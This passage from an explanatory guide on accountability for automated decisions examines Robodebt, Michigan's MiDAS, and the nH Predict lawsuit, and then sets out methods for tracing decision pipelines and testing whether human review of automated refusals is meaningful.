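Each assumption behind the right to object failed for some people. The letters telling Deanna Amato, a local government employee in Melbourne, about her alleged debt went to an old address, so she first learned of it when the government took her tax refund. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the early letters were unclear and left out the number of the dedicated helpline. Someone who had worked in three cafés in 2011 might have had to find payslips from employers that no longer existed.

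Some people did appeal, and won. From March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaged income alone could not prove a debt. The department did not contest these rulings in the tribunal's higher division, which would have published its decision. The appeals cancelled only the debts of the people who brought them, although an appeal system is supposed to help an organisation find its mistakes. The department kept using averaging as the sole basis for other debts until November 2019, when Amato's case in the Federal Court forced the government to concede that her debt was unlawful.

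In 2021 the Federal Court said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion in debts from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 of them. It reduced the averaged debts to zero, refunded the money and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

### What Australia changed

The Royal Commission made 56 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them, at least in principle. The commission proposed a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions, with a clear route to review, a plain explanation on the department's website, and published business rules that outside experts could examine. It also wanted a body with the power to audit such systems.

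Two narrower recommendations in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's response apply to Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits. If the agency plans to exclude a group from a compliance exercise, it should document the criteria and normally show in the technical specification how the software applies them. It should also record on a person's file anything likely to affect their ability to respond to the software's letters. This helps only with circumstances the agency knows about, and the government pointed out that disclosing them is mostly voluntary.

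A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in October 2024, and the government began consulting on the legal framework the following month. From 10 December 2026, an amendment to the Privacy Act will require organisations covered by the Act, including federal agencies, to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially help to make. This meets part of the recommendation about explanation. It would not have helped Amato much, because she did not know she had a debt and so had no reason to read a privacy policy.

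### Michigan treated silence as fraud

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software compared what claimants had told the agency with what employers reported. It too could spread earnings evenly over weeks in which the person had not worked. When the records differed, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire, which included a question about whether she had intentionally given false information to obtain benefits.

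She had ten days to answer the questionnaire. If she missed the deadline or ticked certain answers, MiDAS recorded a finding of fraud. Fraud requires intent, but nobody had considered whether she meant to deceive anyone. The agency often sent the questionnaire to an online account that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended, sometimes years earlier. It then sent the finding the same way, and the 30 days for an appeal could run out before the claimant knew about the finding.

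The penalty was up to four times the alleged overpayment, on top of the repayment. A claimant accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000 plus interest, which the agency could take from her wages and tax refunds.

The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015. A first review of about 22,000 of them found that 93% were wrong. In 2017 the agency announced the results of a larger review, which covered 62,784 findings. It found errors in 85% of the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which an employee had played some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't reliably measure the effect of employee involvement. Still, 44% is a very high error rate for fraud accusations that an employee had handled.

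Claimants then had to argue in court over whether they could sue. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, a state appeal court held in 2017 that the claimants had filed too late, counting from the date of the agency's notices. The Michigan Supreme Court reversed in 2019, counting from the date the agency took their money. In 2022 it held, by four votes to three, that they could claim damages for a breach of their constitutional right to due process, and the state agreed that October to pay $20 million. In a separate federal case, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, an appeal court refused in 2019 to give agency officials immunity at an early stage, because people plainly had a right to notice and a hearing before the state took their property.

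Both systems relied on a reply from someone who might never have seen the letter. A nursing home patient usually knows when her insurer stops paying, so the next case is a better test of the other assumptions.

### The nH Predict suit

Gene Lokken, 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022 and went into rehabilitation. A UnitedHealth affiliate insured him through Medicare Advantage, a private alternative to the US public health insurance for older people. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry, reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) that the insurer stopped paying after about 19 days and that Lokken's family paid for his care for nearly a year until he died.

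Lokken's estate and other patients sued in November 2023 over nH Predict, a predictive model from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It estimates how much care a patient will need by comparing her with similar past patients in a database of about six million. The patients' contracts said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the suit resembles the one against Cigna, although Cigna's software did not contain a model.

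Press reports and social media posts often present the patients' allegations as established. The court has made no finding on any of them:

| Subject | What the patients allege | UnitedHealth's response | What the court has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The model, in place of doctors | Denies it | Left the question for later |
| Pressure on staff | Employees had to follow the model or risk dismissal | Denies it | Ordered the company to produce records on staff evaluation, pay and discipline |
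| Errors | Patients get over 90% of claim denials reversed on appeal | Denies it | Made no finding |
| Appeals | A new denial follows each successful appeal | Denies it | Assumed it was true for the purpose of an early ruling |

That early ruling is the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). Medicare patients normally must go through four levels of appeal before they can sue: two reviews by an independent organisation, a hearing before an administrative judge, and the Medicare Appeals Council. None of the patients had finished this process, but the court let them sue because, if their account was true, finishing was virtually impossible. UnitedHealth allegedly issued another denial whenever a patient won, and paid the few claims that got near the end, so that no case reached a final decision.

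The court also accepted that paying later would not repair the alleged harm. When coverage stops in the middle of treatment, a patient has to pay for the care or leave, and the plaintiffs allege that some who went without care got worse or died. The court dismissed five of the seven claims because federal law overrides them, and let the two contract claims proceed.

In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether the company designed it to replace doctors' judgement. Her *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) refers to a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and the model. The rise does not show who made the denials or whether they were wrong. The order also lets the company withhold the model's data, rules and source code,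 so even patients who have got this far in court will not see exactly how the model reached its estimates.

UnitedHealth's position has become clearer during the case. The 2025 ruling recorded that UnitedHealth denied using nH Predict at all. By 2026, the company accepted that naviHealth had used the tool since July 2019 but argued that it does not make coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026) calls the central allegation false. As of that August, the lawyers had not yet taken testimony from any witness about the facts.

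The company filed its latest answer, the *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), on 4 September. No court has certified the suit as a class action. The May *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the patients until 31 December to request certification, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may slip, because the *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September postponed one deadline and required the parties to propose changes to the others.

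### How often patients appeal and how often they win

National figures are a better guide to the use of appeals than the complaint is, and they cover all denials, whether or not a model was involved. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the American health policy research organisation KFF, analyses requests for approval before treatment. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers bills for treatment patients have already had, under individual plans sold on the federal website HealthCare.gov.

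| Programme | Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that changed the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, before treatment, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Traditional Medicare, before treatment, 2022 | 72,029 | 6.4% | 28.7% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, after treatment, 2024 | About 85 million | Under 1% | About 34% |

The chance of winning an appeal varies widely between programmes and insurers. Within Medicare Advantage, it ranged from 51% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. The first and last rows probably differ partly because the insurers were refusing different things. Only 5% of the reasons HealthCare.gov insurers gave for denials concerned medical necessity, while a quarter were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or a missed deadline. There is often less to argue about in administrative denials.

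KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, which covers the largest companies, explains that insurers had to post their 2025 figures on their websites by 31 March 2026. Word & Brown's *Insurer Prior Authorization Denial Rates Top 18%* (2026) reports that appeals overturned two-thirds of challenged denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid and 32% in individual plans. The Medicare Advantage figure is lower than in 2024, but the two figures come from different datasets, so the fall may not be real.

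Few people appeal in any of these programmes, and one likely reason is that many don't know they can. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of people with insurance believed they had a right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert, and 51% were unsure. Among people with individual plans, 34% believed they had this right.

### Why the success rate is not the error rate

Only 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials were appealed. Appeals changed 80.7% of those, or about 9% of all denials. Nobody rechecked the other 88.5%, which patients accepted, gave up on or never understood, so the 80.7% doesn't show that four in five of all denials are wrong.

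Two insurers can publish identical appeal figures even if one wrongly denies far more requests than the other. Suppose each insurer denies 1,000 requests, and at each, 111 patients appeal and 90 of them win, a success rate of 81%. The first insurer wrongly denied 300 requests. Its patients and their doctors are good at telling a bad denial from a sound one, so 30% of those with a good case appeal, against 3% of the rest. The second insurer wrongly denied 800, and about one in nine of its patients appeal, whether or not they have a good case.

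The reversal rate on appeal is an even weaker measure of the overall error rate when fewer patients appeal. As Potter explains, the "90% error rate" widely attributed to nH Predict is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of a million denials, that would mean 2,000 appeals and 1,800 reversals. The overall error rate could then be anywhere from about 0.2%, if all the unappealed denials were correct, to almost 100%, if they were all wrong.

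A reversal does not always mean the first decision was a mistake. KFF points out that the original request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal. An insurer might also concede a case it thinks it could win because arguing would cost more than the treatment.

Organisations can make the opposite error of treating a lack of appeals as a sign that people are satisfied. Most people who received a Robodebt notice never went to the tribunal. Michigan is the exception among these cases because its agency reviewed fraud findings whether or not the claimant had objected. Unlike the 80.7% and the 90%, its 85% is therefore a real error rate for the findings it reviewed.

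### What someone needs in order to object

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, it cited trade secrets and refused to tell her enough to understand it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on her case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in February 2025.

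The court held that when a decision is automated, the GDPR entitles the person to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data to get the result. It connected this to the right to contest, because she cannot effectively challenge a decision without knowing what it was based on. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible. Sending her the algorithm or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not use either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how much the outcome would have changed if her personal data had been different.

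A company that believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in the explanation and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law generally denied access where it would endanger a business secret, and the court held that a country cannot decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

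This kind of explanation would help the woman in the bank example. Suppose her letter said the bank had recorded her income as £1,200 a month, and that with an income of £2,400 her score would have been 58 instead of 74. She would see that the bank had missed one of her two monthly pay dates, and she could prove it with a payslip. A letter that said only "insufficient income" would probably make her think the bank was strict. But the explanation works only if the bank mentions the field that is wrong. If it told her how her score would have changed with fewer missed payments, that would be true, but she still wouldn't find the error. She therefore needs to see the recorded facts as well as their effect on her score.

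An explanation doesn't supply missing evidence or make an appeal faster. A person facing a debt over income from 2011 could understand how that income was averaged and still have no payslips, so an organisation that waits years to raise a debt should have to obtain the records itself. Someone who needs nursing care this week gains little from winning an appeal in six weeks.

Timing is the easiest of these to change in software. A rule can delay a wage deduction or tax-refund seizure until the time for objecting has passed and someone has dealt with any objection, much as Finnish authorities normally cannot enforce an automated decision until it is final. But this gives everyone a reason to object, including people who know they owe the money. For a debt, the result is mostly a few months' delay. The drawback is greater for nursing care, because the insurer would keep paying for patients who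 turn out not to qualify and might never get the money back. It could limit the loss by paying only until the first independent review, provided that the review takes days. If the deadline passes without an objection, though, the delay has not helped someone like Amato, and the system should check that the letter reached her before it takes anything.

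## How to find every step between a model and a legal decision

An organisation can delay a deduction, or check that a letter arrived, only if it knows which program takes the money and what triggers that program. The first half of an audit therefore lists every step between the model and the legal decision. The auditor should start from the legal effect, such as a deduction or a letter, and work backwards to whatever produced it. This way she will also find programs that nobody connects with the model, whereas the model's developers can tell her only about the uses they know of.

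### Tracing a refusal letter back to the model

At the bank in the example, the auditor first lists everything that changes a customer's position, such as refusal letters, account closures, blocks on new applications and reports to credit reference agencies. The printing contractor's invoices are a good place to look, because the bank pays per letter and the letters have therefore been counted.

She then takes a batch of real cases, say the 311 refusals from Tuesday's run. The print file contains the name of the job that made it. The job scheduler, which starts programs at set times, shows when this job runs (2 a.m.) and who last changed it. The job's code shows which records it selects, here all those with the status "declined".

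Next she looks for every person or program that can write "declined" to the database. This is the step people most easily skip. The database's change log names the account behind each change. Suppose the rules engine wrote 204 of the 311 declines, underwriters wrote 96, and a program installed in 2015 wrote the other 11. That program declines anyone who hasn't uploaded proof of identity within 14 days. Nobody mentioned it in interviews because it has nothing to do with credit. She found it only because the rules engine and the underwriters accounted for just 300 of the 311 letters.

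After the rules engine, the auditor goes to the rule table, finds the version in force that day, and traces each field the rules use. The score arrives through an interface, which passes data between programs. If the model doesn't respond within two seconds, this interface fills in a score of 99 so that the website doesn't hang. The next step is the model itself. If it belongs to a vendor, the bank may never see its code, but the auditor can submit invented applicants and check whether the vendor applies its own rules before returning a score.

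Working backwards misses people who never got a letter, such as applicants whom a prescreen rule turned away, and effects that nobody put on the first list. To help find both, the auditor also works forwards, listing every program with permission to read the score or the status "declined" and finding out what each one does with it. At this bank, the auditor would find the overdraft software, which reads the earlier refusal.

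### A register for the loan path

For each touchpoint, the auditor records the same seven things. This sample, with invented details, covers four touchpoints on the loan path:

| What to record | Score interface | Rules engine | Review queue | Letter job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Model's score, 0 to 100 | Score and date of birth | Applications scoring 50 to 69 | Records with status "declined" |
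| Rule and version | Version 3: wait for the score, then pass it on | Table 12, since 2024: decline at 70 or more | Version 5: oldest first | Version 8: no check for an open review |
| Owner | IT integration team | Risk committee | Head of underwriting | Nobody named |
| Default action | Send 99 if no score arrives | Refer to a person if the score is missing | Decline when the deadline passes | Send letter, close application, block new ones for 90 days |
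| Time limit | 2 seconds | None | 10 working days | 2 a.m. every night |
| Who can stop it | Duty engineer | Risk committee, at its monthly meeting | Head of underwriting | Night operator, for the whole batch only |
| Legal duty | Keep personal data accurate | Safeguards for solely automated decisions | The same safeguards, unless someone considers the file | Tell the applicant about the decision and how to contest it |

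Comparing the columns reveals a fault that is hard to spot in any one column. The rules engine is set to refer an application to a person if the score is missing. But the interface has already replaced the missing score with 99, so the engine declines the applicant and never makes the referral.

The row on who can stop a step often shows a problem. Here the night operator can hold all 311 letters but can't remove just one, so an underwriter still waiting for a payslip can't stop that applicant's refusal from going out. The letter job also has no named owner, so nobody is responsible for adding a check for open reviews.

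Someone who knows the law has to fill in the last row, and she needs more than the design documents to do it. The bank may have designed the review queue as human review, but applications that time out there need the same safeguards as those the rules engine declines. A full register would also have a column for the 90-day block, because the block separately harms an applicant who could have corrected her income figure and reapplied the next day.

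### Why an AI inventory leaves these steps out

Many organisations keep an inventory of their AI systems. A typical entry lists a model's purpose, training data, developer and latest test results. The bank's data scientists could complete this entry without knowing that the letter job exists. The risk committee owns the cut-off, underwriting owns the queue and IT operations owns the schedule, and none of them would think of what they own as AI.

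Organisations also disagree about which systems to count. The Inlichtingenbureau, a Dutch body that compares benefit recipients' records with other data and alerts municipalities to discrepancies, said on its website that it used no algorithms that predict, classify or associate. In the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), a list of questions and answers from the Dutch lower house, members of parliament asked how this fitted with a recent audit of one of its algorithms. The government replied that the algorithm consisted of simple rules of the form "if A and B, then C". Both statements can be true, but an inventory of predictive systems would have left the algorithm out.

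Inventories have gaps even for AI. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 AI systems, of which only 5% appeared in the government's public Algorithm Register. The court also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. New York City relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson said the latest annual report documented a record number of tools, but that number doesn't show how many are missing. Counting letters avoids this problem because the total doesn't depend on what teams choose to report.

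The UK's public register uses a better criterion, requiring central government departments to list tools that significantly influence decisions with public effect, whatever the technology. According to the ICO, the register held just over 100 systems in November 2025.

### Which frameworks cover a rules engine fed by a model

For large UK banks, the main text on model risk is SS1/23, *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority. The authority defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into output. The scoring model clearly meets this definition. Written decision rules generally don't, but if they are complex and materially affect business decisions, the bank should consider applying the relevant parts of the framework to them. For other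 rules, the authority expects "sound and clearly documented management controls".

The rule "decline if the score is 70 or more" matters a great deal to applicants but isn't complex, so it probably gets only the lighter treatment. When banks asked which rules the Prudential Regulation Authority had in mind, it gave electronic trading and financial crime systems as examples in *PS6/23* (2023), its response to the consultation. Financial crime systems could include a program that freezes accounts. In SS1/23, the authority also expects firms to have rigorous change control for the systems in which a model runs, and an inventory that compares each model's intended use with its actual use. An auditor can start from a model's inventory entry and ask for the rules. But the statement applies only to firms with permission to use their own models to calculate the capital they must hold, so it doesn't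 cover many smaller lenders. The authority's *LIAF01/26* (2026) amended SS1/23 in April without changing the policy.

American banks have less direction on which steps to include. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators in April, replaced guidance from 2011. It excludes rule-based processes that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind their design or use. A bank could cite this exclusion to leave out its rules engine. An examiner might answer that the risk committee chose 70 by weighing expected losses against lost business, which is economic reasoning. The disagreement has little practical effect, because the guidance isn't enforceable and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone.

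The American guidance also leaves out generative AI and AI agents, so it wouldn't cover an agent that marks accounts as suspected fraud. At the same time, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, withdrew its 1997 guidance for examining credit-scoring models. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the regulators planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents.

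Two general frameworks let organisations decide which parts of a process to include. The US standards agency NIST published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It defines AI systems broadly, including those that produce decisions, and encourages organisations to map the setting in which they use a system. A careful team would include the rules engine and the letters in that map. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for managing AI, and companies can be certified as meeting them. But each company defines the scope of its own management system, so a certificate can be valid for the bank's scoring model without covering the letter job.

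A data protection impact assessment has the widest scope of the five. The GDPR and its UK counterpart require one when an organisation systematically and extensively evaluates people by automated means and uses the results to make decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The organisation must describe the planned processing, whether or not it uses AI, so the assessment should cover the points table as well as the model.

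| Framework | Scoring model | "Decline at 70 or more" | Letter job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prudential Regulation Authority, SS1/23 | Yes | Documented controls, and more if complex and material | Documented controls at most |
| Federal Reserve and other US regulators | Yes | Probably not | No |
| NIST AI framework | Yes | If the organisation includes it | If the organisation includes it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | If within the chosen scope | If within the chosen scope | If within the chosen scope |
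| Data protection impact assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The weakness of an impact assessment is that a project team writes it before launch, when it can describe only what the team intends to build. The law requires a review when the risk changes, but someone has to notice the change. Attaching the touchpoint register to the assessment would give the reviewer a record against which to check for changes.

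### What Dutch auditors found in nine algorithms

In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine systems against requirements it had drawn up the year before. The requirements covered governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT management, and all four areas included ethical questions. The court picked systems that seemed risky and had a large impact, so its results don't describe Dutch government algorithms in general.

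The full report from the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), sorts the nine algorithms by complexity and by role. Four, all technically simple, made some decisions automatically. These decisions concerned housing benefit, state pensions, medical fitness to drive, and grants to businesses that lost income in the pandemic. The two complex algorithms, one for checking passport photos and one for forecasting crime, only supported officials. An inventory limited to complex AI would therefore have missed every system that made decisions.

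The court followed one system, which handled pandemic grants, through the whole process by interviewing staff and reading procedures. A risk model compared each application with data such as tax returns. If it rated the risk low, the software approved the grant with no official involved, and the money arrived within five days. High-risk and complex applications went to an official, who could ask for more information before deciding. The government later told parliament that a person checked every refusal.

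The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) reports that three of the nine met all the requirements: the fitness-to-drive system, one that matches traffic fines to number plates, and the Inlichtingenbureau's. Among the others, the migration directorate and the passport office had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what, and the police did not check their crime forecasts for bias. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data, which for a rules engine would mean not knowing who could change a threshold.

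The algorithm passed the audit, but the government told parliament that it had no figures on how often municipalities acted on the Inlichtingenbureau's alerts, whether the alerts were correct, or what happened afterwards. The information ended where the municipalities took over. Tracing backwards from a reduced benefit payment would have started with the municipality.

The same answers contain details that any register should include. A person always reviews a fitness decision that would stop someone from driving. The passport system records which official made the decision and which version of the software was in use. If an official accepts a photo against the software's advice, linked systems keep the reason for 16 years.

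The police and the migration directorate resisted some of the findings. The justice minister said the police had mostly taken the necessary measures in the areas the court criticized, but had not documented them well enough. He may be right, but Uber lost in Amsterdam largely because of similar gaps in documentation. The court now examines three algorithms in its yearly audit, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). In February 2026, NL Times reported that the police had discontinued the crime-forecasting system.

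### How New York employers can exclude themselves

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law requires employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish it and tell candidates about the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that these audits compare outcomes only by race and gender. They therefore don't show whether anyone read a rejected application.

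The New York State Comptroller audited how New York City enforced Local Law 144 in the law's first two years, to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the city's department had found one. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and checked compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city has promised to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations.

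Better enforcement affects only employers the law covers. Fisher Phillips' *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes NYC's AI bias audit law* explains that the law covers a tool only if it plays a predominant role in the decision. An employer whose managers play that role can properly say it isn't covered. Under rules the city adopted in 2023, a tool plays a predominant role if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

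In the earlier example of 400 job applicants, the employer may believe that the manager decides, because she chooses whom to hire from the shortlist of 20. But the employer rejected the other 380 solely on the software's ranking. An auditor will discover this by starting from the 380 rejection emails, but probably not by starting from the job offer.

Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every published audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports, including audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An outsider can't tell whether the rest don't use such a tool, consider themselves exempt or are breaking the law. The city could narrow this down by asking employers that consider themselves exempt how many of the applications they rejected were opened by a person.

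### Which changes should reopen the legal assessment

A register goes out of date as soon as someone edits a rule. Most IT departments already have change control, a procedure for approving and recording changes to software, but it mainly guards against breakdowns. A change should also reopen the legal assessment if it can alter who gets an adverse decision, which cases a person considers, what that person can see or do, or when the decision takes effect. In practice this covers:

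- A new threshold or knock-out rule, or a new default for an empty field. Fixing a spelling mistake in a letter doesn't count, but changing the paragraph that gives the reason does.
- A new model version, even if the threshold stays at 70, and any new use of an existing score. The American guidance recommends considering extra analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose, for example by using a loan score to set overdraft limits.
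- A shorter deadline or a different run time. If the letter job moves from Friday to every night, underwriters lose up to a week in which they could have corrected a refusal.
- A fall in staffing, or a rise in referrals, that leaves reviewers unable to open every file.
- A change in the law. The Australian software that cancelled 964 people's benefits kept working as before after the law began to require discretion.

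Staffing and legal changes need their own triggers, because nobody submits an IT request when an underwriter resigns. The lender with seven underwriters could set an alert for any month with more than 2,100 referrals, the most they can open in total.

Before releasing a change to its rules or a model, the lender can run last month's applications through the old and new versions. It should compare the route each application took as well as the result. If both versions refuse an applicant but only the old one would have sent her file to an underwriter, she has lost a human review.

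Small changes can also add up. The Prudential Regulation Authority warns of this in *PS6/23* for models that recalibrate themselves, and the warning applies equally to thresholds. Suppose the lender requires a legal check only for changes that affect more than 200 applicants a month. Its credit manager lowers the threshold four times in a year, and each time another 150 applicants a month go straight to refusal. No single change triggers the check, but together they remove the chance of a review for 600 applicants a month. If the lender compared each new version with the one lawyers last assessed, instead of with the previous release, the second change would trigger the check.

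Switching a system off is also a change. The Netherlands Court of Audit found that when the Dutch Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. The consequences could be worse at the lender, because if it turned off its model and sent all 10,000 applications to the seven underwriters, the timer would refuse the 7,900 they had no time to open.

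## How to test whether the human review is real

A register lists the steps at which a person is supposed to consider a case, but it can't show that anyone does. The second half of an audit checks this by testing the organisation's logs, cases and reviewers.

Asking the organisation gives only a rough answer. In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, asked the Dutch tax administration about the tools it uses to select tax returns and other cases for extra attention. More than 100 were in use, and only a few relied on machine learning to set or weight their criteria. The tax administration reported human intervention for more than three quarters of the tools and none for almost 15%, and it didn't know for a few. In *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), which lists these answers, the authority tells the tax administration to find out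 whether the reported intervention is meaningful. A tool without any human intervention can still be lawful, for example if its results don't significantly affect anyone.

### Calculating review coverage

The main figure to calculate is review coverage:

**Review coverage = adverse decisions that a person meaningfully considered before they took effect ÷ all adverse decisions**

At the lender with 4,000 declines a month, coverage is 27.5% if the underwriters properly considered all 1,100 declined files they opened. If 400 of these were logged as open for less than ten seconds, which is too short to consider an application, coverage is at most 17.5%. The true figure may be lower, because an underwriter can keep a file open for half an hour without reading it.

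The result also depends on counting every adverse decision. If a prescreen rule turned away another 1,000 people before they got an application number, coverage is 700 out of 5,000, or 14%. The lender should calculate separate figures for different products and groups of applicants, since a reasonable average can include a group whose refusals nobody reviews.

Low coverage is a fault when a lender says, or the law requires, that a person considers each loan refusal. Otherwise, a UK lender may automate most refusals if it provides the legal safeguards.

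### Putting the events in order

The auditor can use an event log to check whether a review came before the legal effect. The log lists events, each with at least a case number, a description and a time. Since the late 1990s, computer scientists such as Wil van der Aalst have developed methods, known as process mining, for reconstructing how an organisation works from these logs. Process mining software sorts each case's events by time and groups cases that went through the same steps in the same order. The auditor then compares these paths with the written procedure, which is called conformance checking. She also needs to know which user account produced each event, so that she can tell people from programs.

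For the lender's 4,000 declines, the result might look like this:

| Order of events | Declines |
|---|---|
| Rules engine declines, letter goes out | 2,000 |
| Rules engine refers, deadline passes, letter goes out | 900 |
| Rules engine refers, underwriter opens file, underwriter declines, letter goes out | 1,040 |
| Rules engine refers, underwriter opens file, letter goes out, underwriter declines | 60 |

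In the last 60 cases, the letter job ran before the underwriter had decided, but a simple count of opened files would still include them. If these 60 don't overlap with the 400 files that were open for less than ten seconds, 640 declines remain and coverage is at most 16%.

The auditor has to correctly identify which event has the legal effect. For a loan, the entry that blocks new applications may come hours before the letter. For a debt, the notice may create a duty to pay weeks before anyone deducts money.

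Process mining can't recover what the systems didn't record. An underwriter may have read a printout or phoned the applicant without leaving a trace. System clocks can also differ. If one system uses British summer time and another doesn't, a review done before a letter was sent can appear to come after it. The auditor should therefore follow a few known cases by hand before trusting the table.

### Comparing time spent with time needed

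The lender's managers might divide seven underwriters' working hours by the number of files they opened and get an average of 32 minutes per file. That average would look ample even though the underwriters opened 400 of the files for only a few seconds.

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) suggests going through the process several times with reviewers, using invented data if necessary, to estimate how long they usually take. It sets no minimum time for a review because the time needed depends on the decision. The regulator put the guide out for consultation in March 2025 and, according to its *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), published the final version that July.

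Suppose three of the lender's underwriters each read 20 invented files, and the fastest careful reading takes four minutes. Of the 640 remaining declines, 240 were reviewed in less time than that. If the underwriters didn't properly consider any of those 240, coverage drops to 400 out of 4,000, or 10%. But some of the files may have been very short, so the auditor should read a sample before she excludes them all.

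Underwriters who know that someone is timing them may leave files open during lunch to look diligent. To check for this, the auditor can compare how long each file was open with its page count. Reading 40 pages generally takes longer than reading four, so if an underwriter's times don't vary with page count, they probably don't measure reading. The auditor can also check whether the underwriter opened the attached documents, although staff can learn to click on those as well.

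Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that more detailed monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly. An underwriter who wants to spend an hour on a difficult case may hesitate if her manager will ask why. Using timing data to find problems in the process is safer than using it to rank staff.

### Following each override

A starting point for further investigation, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, is the number of times a reviewer rejects the algorithm's result. The rejection rate is ambiguous on its own. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about the officers' independence.

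If a lender assigns files at random, it can learn more from the reversal rate by breaking it down by reviewer and outcome. Suppose two underwriters each receive 150 files with a proposed refusal, and one reverses 18 while the other reverses none. Because the files were assigned at random, differences between them are unlikely to explain such a large gap. The second underwriter may be copying the software, or the first may be too generous. The lender needs cases with known answers to tell which.

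The auditor also checks that overrides last by looking up every result a reviewer changed, the next morning and again a month later, including in other systems that hold a copy. If the lender's underwriters approved 1,000 referred applications, but a nightly sync set 20 of them back to "declined", declines rise from 4,000 to 4,020. Those 20 don't count as reviewed refusals, because the underwriters approved them. Coverage only falls from 16% to 15.9%, so without this test the lender would miss those 20 refusals.

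### What the reviewer could see and do

A reviewer may spend enough time on a case but lack the facts or the power to change it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends sitting with a reviewer and going through the process on her screen. The auditor needs to look at the version of the screen the reviewer used when she made the decisions, because a later redesign may have added information she didn't have.

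The layout can also influence the reviewer. In the regulator's example, a red risk score can imply that someone has committed fraud when they haven't. If a list sorts people alphabetically by town, someone from Amsterdam may be more likely to face an investigation than someone from Zoetermeer.

The auditor should then ask the reviewer to reverse a test case from beginning to end. This catches faults that a written policy doesn't reveal. The Dutch guide describes a manager who receives an automatic warning about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that the system has linked it to the wrong person. He has the formal authority to correct it, but nobody has ever told him how, so the warning stands.

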